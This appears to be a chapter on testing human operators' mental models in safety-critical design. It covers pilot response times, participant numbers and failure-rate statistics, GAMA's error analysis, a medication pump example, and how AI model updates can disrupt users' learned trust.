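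Some FAA staff see a drawback in testing with a more varied group of pilots. For *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a report by the US transport department's Volpe Center, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) interviewed ten FAA staff about the boards that decide what training a new aircraft requires. These boards usually test two or three crews in addition to FAA pilots. US law requires manufacturers to include pilots from foreign airlines in their evaluations, but several of the staff thought this would make the results harder to interpret because the FAA has no control over those pilots' training. Cardosi and colleagues add that the more performance varies, the more pilots a test needs to show a reliable trend.

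The test should include foreign pilots because they will fly the aircraft. The statistical objection to including them is correct, but leaving them out only hides the variation. If the budget allows just three crews, it is better to treat the test as a search for problems than as a measurement.

The same applies to participants who do unusually badly. Cardosi and colleagues report that the boards have sometimes had to decide whether to discount one pilot's result as an outlier, and have used expert judgement without recording their reasons. That pilot may be the most useful person in the test for a designer who wants a system to tolerate different mental models, so nobody should discount the result before finding out what the pilot believed.

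### What is known about response times

A designer who needs a response time would like to look it up. Cardosi and colleagues searched the literature and found little to use, partly because manufacturers treat their own measurements as trade secrets. Some of what they did find comes from simulators:

| Situation | Time to respond |
|---|---|
| An alert that requires immediate action | 8 to 11 seconds: 2–3 to notice it, 5–6 to decide, 1–2 to begin |
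| An instruction to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | 1 to 7 seconds |
| The same kind of instruction, 40 seconds after a first warning about the other aircraft | Under 2 seconds |
| The automation unexpectedly stops a descent | 18 seconds on average, among pilots who responded correctly |

The last row comes from a 2015 experiment by Dehais and colleagues at a French aerospace school. Only 7 of the 16 pilots worked out what had happened and slowed down, so the average leaves out the other 9. When the display showed the conflict between the pilots' settings and the automation, all the pilots responded correctly and faster.

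Cardosi and colleagues warn that simulator results are a best case, and that times from one task or group of pilots may not apply to another. They name several gaps in the research:

- Nobody has collected pilots' response times and errors in one place where regulators can check a manufacturer's assumptions against them.
- Researchers know too little about how one failure affects the way pilots handle the next.
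- US rules say that an aircraft must not require "exceptional" piloting skill, but there is no measurable definition of it.
- There is no established plan for collecting data on pilots' performance after a design has won approval.

They suggest starting with existing safety reports, with the names removed. They don't want a table of standard error rates, because people vary too much with training, fatigue and context for one figure to fit.

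In its 2023 review of the 737 MAX recommendations, GAMA called for a method of demonstrating realistic response times, including the effect of surprise, with representative pilots. The results would feed back into the design and its safety analysis. A manufacturer that tests five crews should not treat the slowest time as the upper limit. There is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of the five is among the slowest 5% of all crews, so the true limit is probably longer.

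### Finding out what participants believe

A count of successes doesn't show what participants were thinking, so the designer needs another way to find out.

| Method | With the pump | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction questions | "You switch the pump off and on. Which unit is it in now?" | The question hints that the unit might change, and a guess may be right |
| Teach-back | The nurse explains the pump to someone who has never used one | Good talkers do well, and people may recite a course they don't follow in practice |
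| Scenario freeze | The simulator stops, the screen goes blank, and the nurse says how much drug is flowing and what will happen next | The pause disturbs the task, and the answers depend partly on memory |

A nurse who guesses between two units will be right half the time, so one prediction question is not enough. With five independent questions, the chance of guessing them all correctly would be about 3%.

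Teach-back is best for discovering beliefs that the designer had not listed, since the nurse chooses what to mention. But it can underestimate people's understanding, because Kendall and Oprea found that many people who predict a system well can't describe the model they are using. Prediction questions can overestimate it, because they test only the situations the designer thought to ask about.

In a 1994 experiment, Sarter and Woods had pilots fly a simulated route that included probes, which were events and questions chosen to expose gaps in their understanding of the flight management system. Fourteen of the pilots (70%) had trouble with tasks such as abandoning a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on, or saying when the go-around mode would become available during landing. These gaps might never have appeared on a routine flight. Cardosi and colleagues recommend the experiment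 as a template for studying how crews manage several faults.

Any question can also teach people what to look for. A nurse who has just been asked "Which unit is it in now?" will probably check the unit on the next pump, so it is safer to watch people first and question them afterwards. If the designer needs to pause the task to ask questions, a second group can do the task without pauses to show whether the interruptions changed anything.

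### How many participants are enough?

Suppose a share *p* of all nurses would fail to stop the overdose. If *n* nurses chosen at random take part, the chance that every one of them succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, a perfect result rules out any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still possible is

***p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).**

| Participants, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
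|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The response assumption for the pump was that at least 95% of nurses would stop it within ten minutes. To support that, the hospital needs to test 59 nurses with no failures. If one nurse fails, it needs to test 93 in total.

GAMA's three to five crews fall in the top two rows, but GAMA doesn't suggest using them to estimate failure rates. Small tests are good at finding common problems. If 40% of crews would make a certain error, there is a 92% chance that at least one of five crews will make it. If only 5% would, the chance falls to 23%.

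Even if all 59 nurses in a random sample succeed, a minority of the workforce may still be dangerously likely to fail. Suppose 5% of the nurses believe that every pump uses milligrams. The sample would include about three of them, and three successes can't rule out a failure rate of 63% within that group. A random sample of 15 would have a 46% chance of including none. The hospital learns much more by recruiting 59 nurses who hold the belief, since 59 successes would then show that no more than 5% of that group fail. In the notation used earlier, this limits *q*ₘ for the mental model that worries the hospital most. The hospital still has to find out *p*ₘ, the share of nurses who hold the belief, perhaps by asking the whole workforce a few prediction questions.

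The calculation assumes that the participants are independent. Twenty nurses who each face three overdoses don't count as sixty independent tests, because a nurse with a wrong mental model will tend to fail all three. Fifteen nurses who learned from the same colleague may not be independent either, because they may share the same gap in understanding.

No test with people can demonstrate very low failure rates. The typical operators in the earlier illustration failed once in 100,000 demands, and showing this would take about 300,000 demands without a failure. When a design needs that level of safety, the evidence has to come from something other than people's performance, such as a limit function or an exhaustive check by computer. The pump's limit of 15 mg/h is easier to test because no nurses are needed. A machine can press keys in millions of sequences overnight while another instrument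 measures the flow.

Tests with people are most useful for comparing displays, finding beliefs nobody expected, and checking operators' responses where the design can tolerate a few failures in a hundred.

### Analysing the errors that tests miss

GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) sets out a way to look for errors without waiting for a pilot to make them:

1. Bring together people who know human factors, flying, the system's design and system safety.
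2. State the assumptions. The crew are qualified, rested and alert, and make mistakes anyway.
3. Break the crew's work down into tasks.
4. Compare each task with a list of error types, such as leaving it out, doing it too late, or doing it on the wrong control.
5. Describe what would happen in each phase of flight if nothing prevented or corrected the error, and rate how severe that would be.
6. List the features that would help, and check that each would be available and effective.
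7. Describe the event again with those features, and give it a new rating.
8. Accept the error if the worst rating is "major" or lower. If it is "hazardous" or "catastrophic", change the design.

The last step applies to errors in normal conditions. GAMA sets no fixed threshold for errors made when the crew are already dealing with a failure, because the failure itself may be hazardous.

GAMA separates features that change the consequences of an error from those that only make it less likely. An interlock that keeps thrust reversers from opening in flight can lower the severity rating, as can an alert that gives the crew time to correct a mistake. A guard over a switch cannot, because the result is just as bad if someone lifts the guard. For the pump, a hard limit would lower the rating, but showing the unit in larger letters would not. If an error is still hazardous or worse after all practicable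 measures, the manufacturer may argue that, because of guards and similar features, it can't reasonably be expected in service.

GAMA has two weaknesses when operators hold different mental models. It recommends assessing one error at a time, but a single wrong belief can cause several. For example, a nurse who thinks all pumps use milligrams types 10, checks the screen, sees 10 and is satisfied. An analyst who assesses the errors separately might count her check as protection against her typing error. GAMA also lets the analyst count one pilot noticing the other's mistake as protection, which works only if the second pilot doesn't share the belief behind it. The designer can correct for both weaknesses by repeating the analysis for each mental model and assuming the same belief throughout.

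The other weakness is in how to decide which errors are reasonable to expect. GAMA's examples of errors that a manufacturer might leave out include operating a distant control unrelated to the task. Few people would do that by accident, but someone who learned on a machine with a different layout might do it on purpose.

### Teaching people the wrong model on purpose

Rare beliefs are hard to recruit for, so a designer can create them. To test the belief that every pump uses milligrams, the experimenter could proceed as follows:

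1. Build a simulated pump that accepts only milligrams, and let half the participants practise on it until they are fluent.
2. Let the other half practise on an accurate simulation of the real pump.
3. Confirm with prediction questions that the two groups have learned different rules.
4. Give everyone the real design, set to mL/h, with an order for 10 mg/h.
5. Count how many in each group start an overdose, how many notice, and how long they take.

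If the first group does about as well as the second, the display or the limit is making up for the wrong belief. If it does much worse, the designer has found a dangerous mental model before it appears on a ward.

GAMA points out that provoking an error in a test may mean priming the participants, which can distort the result. This matters less here because the lesson is meant to give participants the belief, so that the test can show what happens to people who hold it rather than how often nurses make the mistake. A stronger objection is that an hour's practice is unlikely to produce a belief as firm as one built up over years. Participants may drop it at the first odd reading, whereas a nurse who had held it for years would explain the reading away. Failures in this kind of test are therefore more convincing than successes, and it is worth including some nurses who come from milligram-only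 wards.

Teaching nurses a false rule could also put patients at risk, because the nurses might apply it on their next shift. In its guide on selecting pilots, GAMA warns of a similar problem, that people who repeatedly practise demanding failures may carry the responses over to other aircraft, where they could be wrong. Before the nurses go back to work, the experimenter should tell them what was false, have them practise the correct version, and check that they have learned it. Student nurses who are not yet treating patients would be a safer choice.

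### When an update makes people wrong

Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), studied people who take advice from an AI system and then decide for themselves. In their example, a doctor learns over a year that she can trust the system's advice about elderly patients. An update then makes the system more accurate overall but less accurate for elderly patients.

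This can make the decisions worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the patients are elderly and the doctor is right 90% of the time when she decides alone.

| | Elderly patients | Other patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version of the AI | 98% | 70% | 84% |
| New version of the AI | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Doctor using the old version | 98% | 90% | 94% |
| Doctor using the new version in the same way | 90% | 90% | 90% |

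Before the update, the doctor follows the AI for elderly patients and decides for herself about the rest. The update raises the AI's accuracy by 8 percentage points, but if her habits don't change, her own accuracy falls by 4 points. Even if she learns to follow the new version for the other patients, she will be right only 92% of the time, because the old version was most accurate where she most needed help.

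Bansal and colleagues confirmed in experiments that a more accurate update can harm the team's performance when it conflicts with what the user has learned. They call an update *compatible* if it fits the mental model the user built with the previous version. A simple measure of compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right. They also added a term to the formula used to train the AI, so that developers can trade some accuracy for compatibility and see how much of one they lose by gaining more of the other.

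Later machine learning research often calls the newly wrong cases *negative flips*, and much of it looks for ways to train models that produce fewer of them. But counting flips measures only the software. Ten flips scattered at random may matter less than ten in a group of patients for whom the doctor has stopped checking its output. The designer still has to test the update with people who know the old version well, including some who haven't read the release notes.

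An update to ordinary software can cause the same problem. If the pump's maker changes the rule so that the pump keeps its unit when someone switches it off and on, nurses who knew the old rule will be wrong, while those who thought the two kinds of stop were the same will be right. A ward with some updated pumps and some old ones is worse, because neither belief is right for every pump. The hospital should update a whole ward at once or make the two versions look different.

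Aviation rules have a similar gap. In its 2023 review, GAMA asks the FAA to consider changes in the crew's role, procedures and training when deciding how thoroughly to re-examine a modified aircraft. It also says checks on crew behaviour should extend beyond the parts that changed, since a new function can affect how pilots use an old one.

### What to watch once the system is in use

In the same review, GAMA recommends a closed loop linking in-service data, human factors tests, design and safety analysis. The manufacturer would give airlines and training providers a summary of its assumptions about pilots, and airlines would watch for signs that those assumptions were failing. In its error-analysis method, GAMA notes that people who collect safety reports often work separately from those who design the equipment, so a surprising report may never reach the engineer who could use it.

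Some signs suggest that an operator's mental model and the machine have parted company, although each can have a harmless explanation.

| Signal | What it may mean | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Operators override the automation where designers expected them to leave it alone | They predicted something different | They saw something that the sensors missed |
| Someone changes a mode and changes it back within seconds | The machine didn't do what they expected | A slip of the finger |
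| The same question keeps coming up on the ward or the helpline | The display doesn't answer it | A group of new staff |
| A limit blocks a command | The command followed from a wrong belief | A typing error, or a limit that is too low |

The last signal is particularly useful because each time the pump blocks a rate above 15 mg/h, it records a dose that might otherwise have harmed someone. The hospital can count these near misses and ask the nurses about them while they still remember what happened.

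If nobody overrides an AI system for a month, the operators may understand it perfectly or may have stopped checking it. Hospitals can find out which is true by inserting a few test cases with known errors, provided that nobody acts on them in caring for a real patient.

The data should also show whether several events involve the same person. If 100 mode reversals come from 80 nurses, the display probably confuses almost everyone. If they come from four, those nurses may share a wrong belief, and the hospital can find out where they learned it. Removing all identifying details, as Cardosi and colleagues suggest for published safety reports, would make it impossible to tell these cases apart. A code for each nurse, held by someone outside the nurses' management, would preserve the distinction while protecting nurses from blame. Without that protection, they may stop reporting.

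### When to redesign

Hospitals and manufacturers should agree on the triggers before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain the evidence away. For the pump, these might be:

- A nurse with an understandable belief reaches an unacceptable state, or would have reached it if a colleague had not happened to step in. One credible case is enough.
- A response assumption fails. If 95% of nurses really stopped an overdose within ten minutes, there would be only about a 1.6% chance of seeing four or more late responses in the first 20 cases. Four late responses should therefore reopen the safety analysis.
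- A confusion comes back after the hospital has retrained the staff. More training is unlikely to cure it.
- Overrides or mode reversals rise sharply after an update. The hospital should go back to the old version, if that is safe, while the maker finds out why.

Other signals can lead to a smaller response. If only nurses from one agency are confused about something, and their confusion can't lead to an overdose, the hospital can correct the agency's training without changing the pump.
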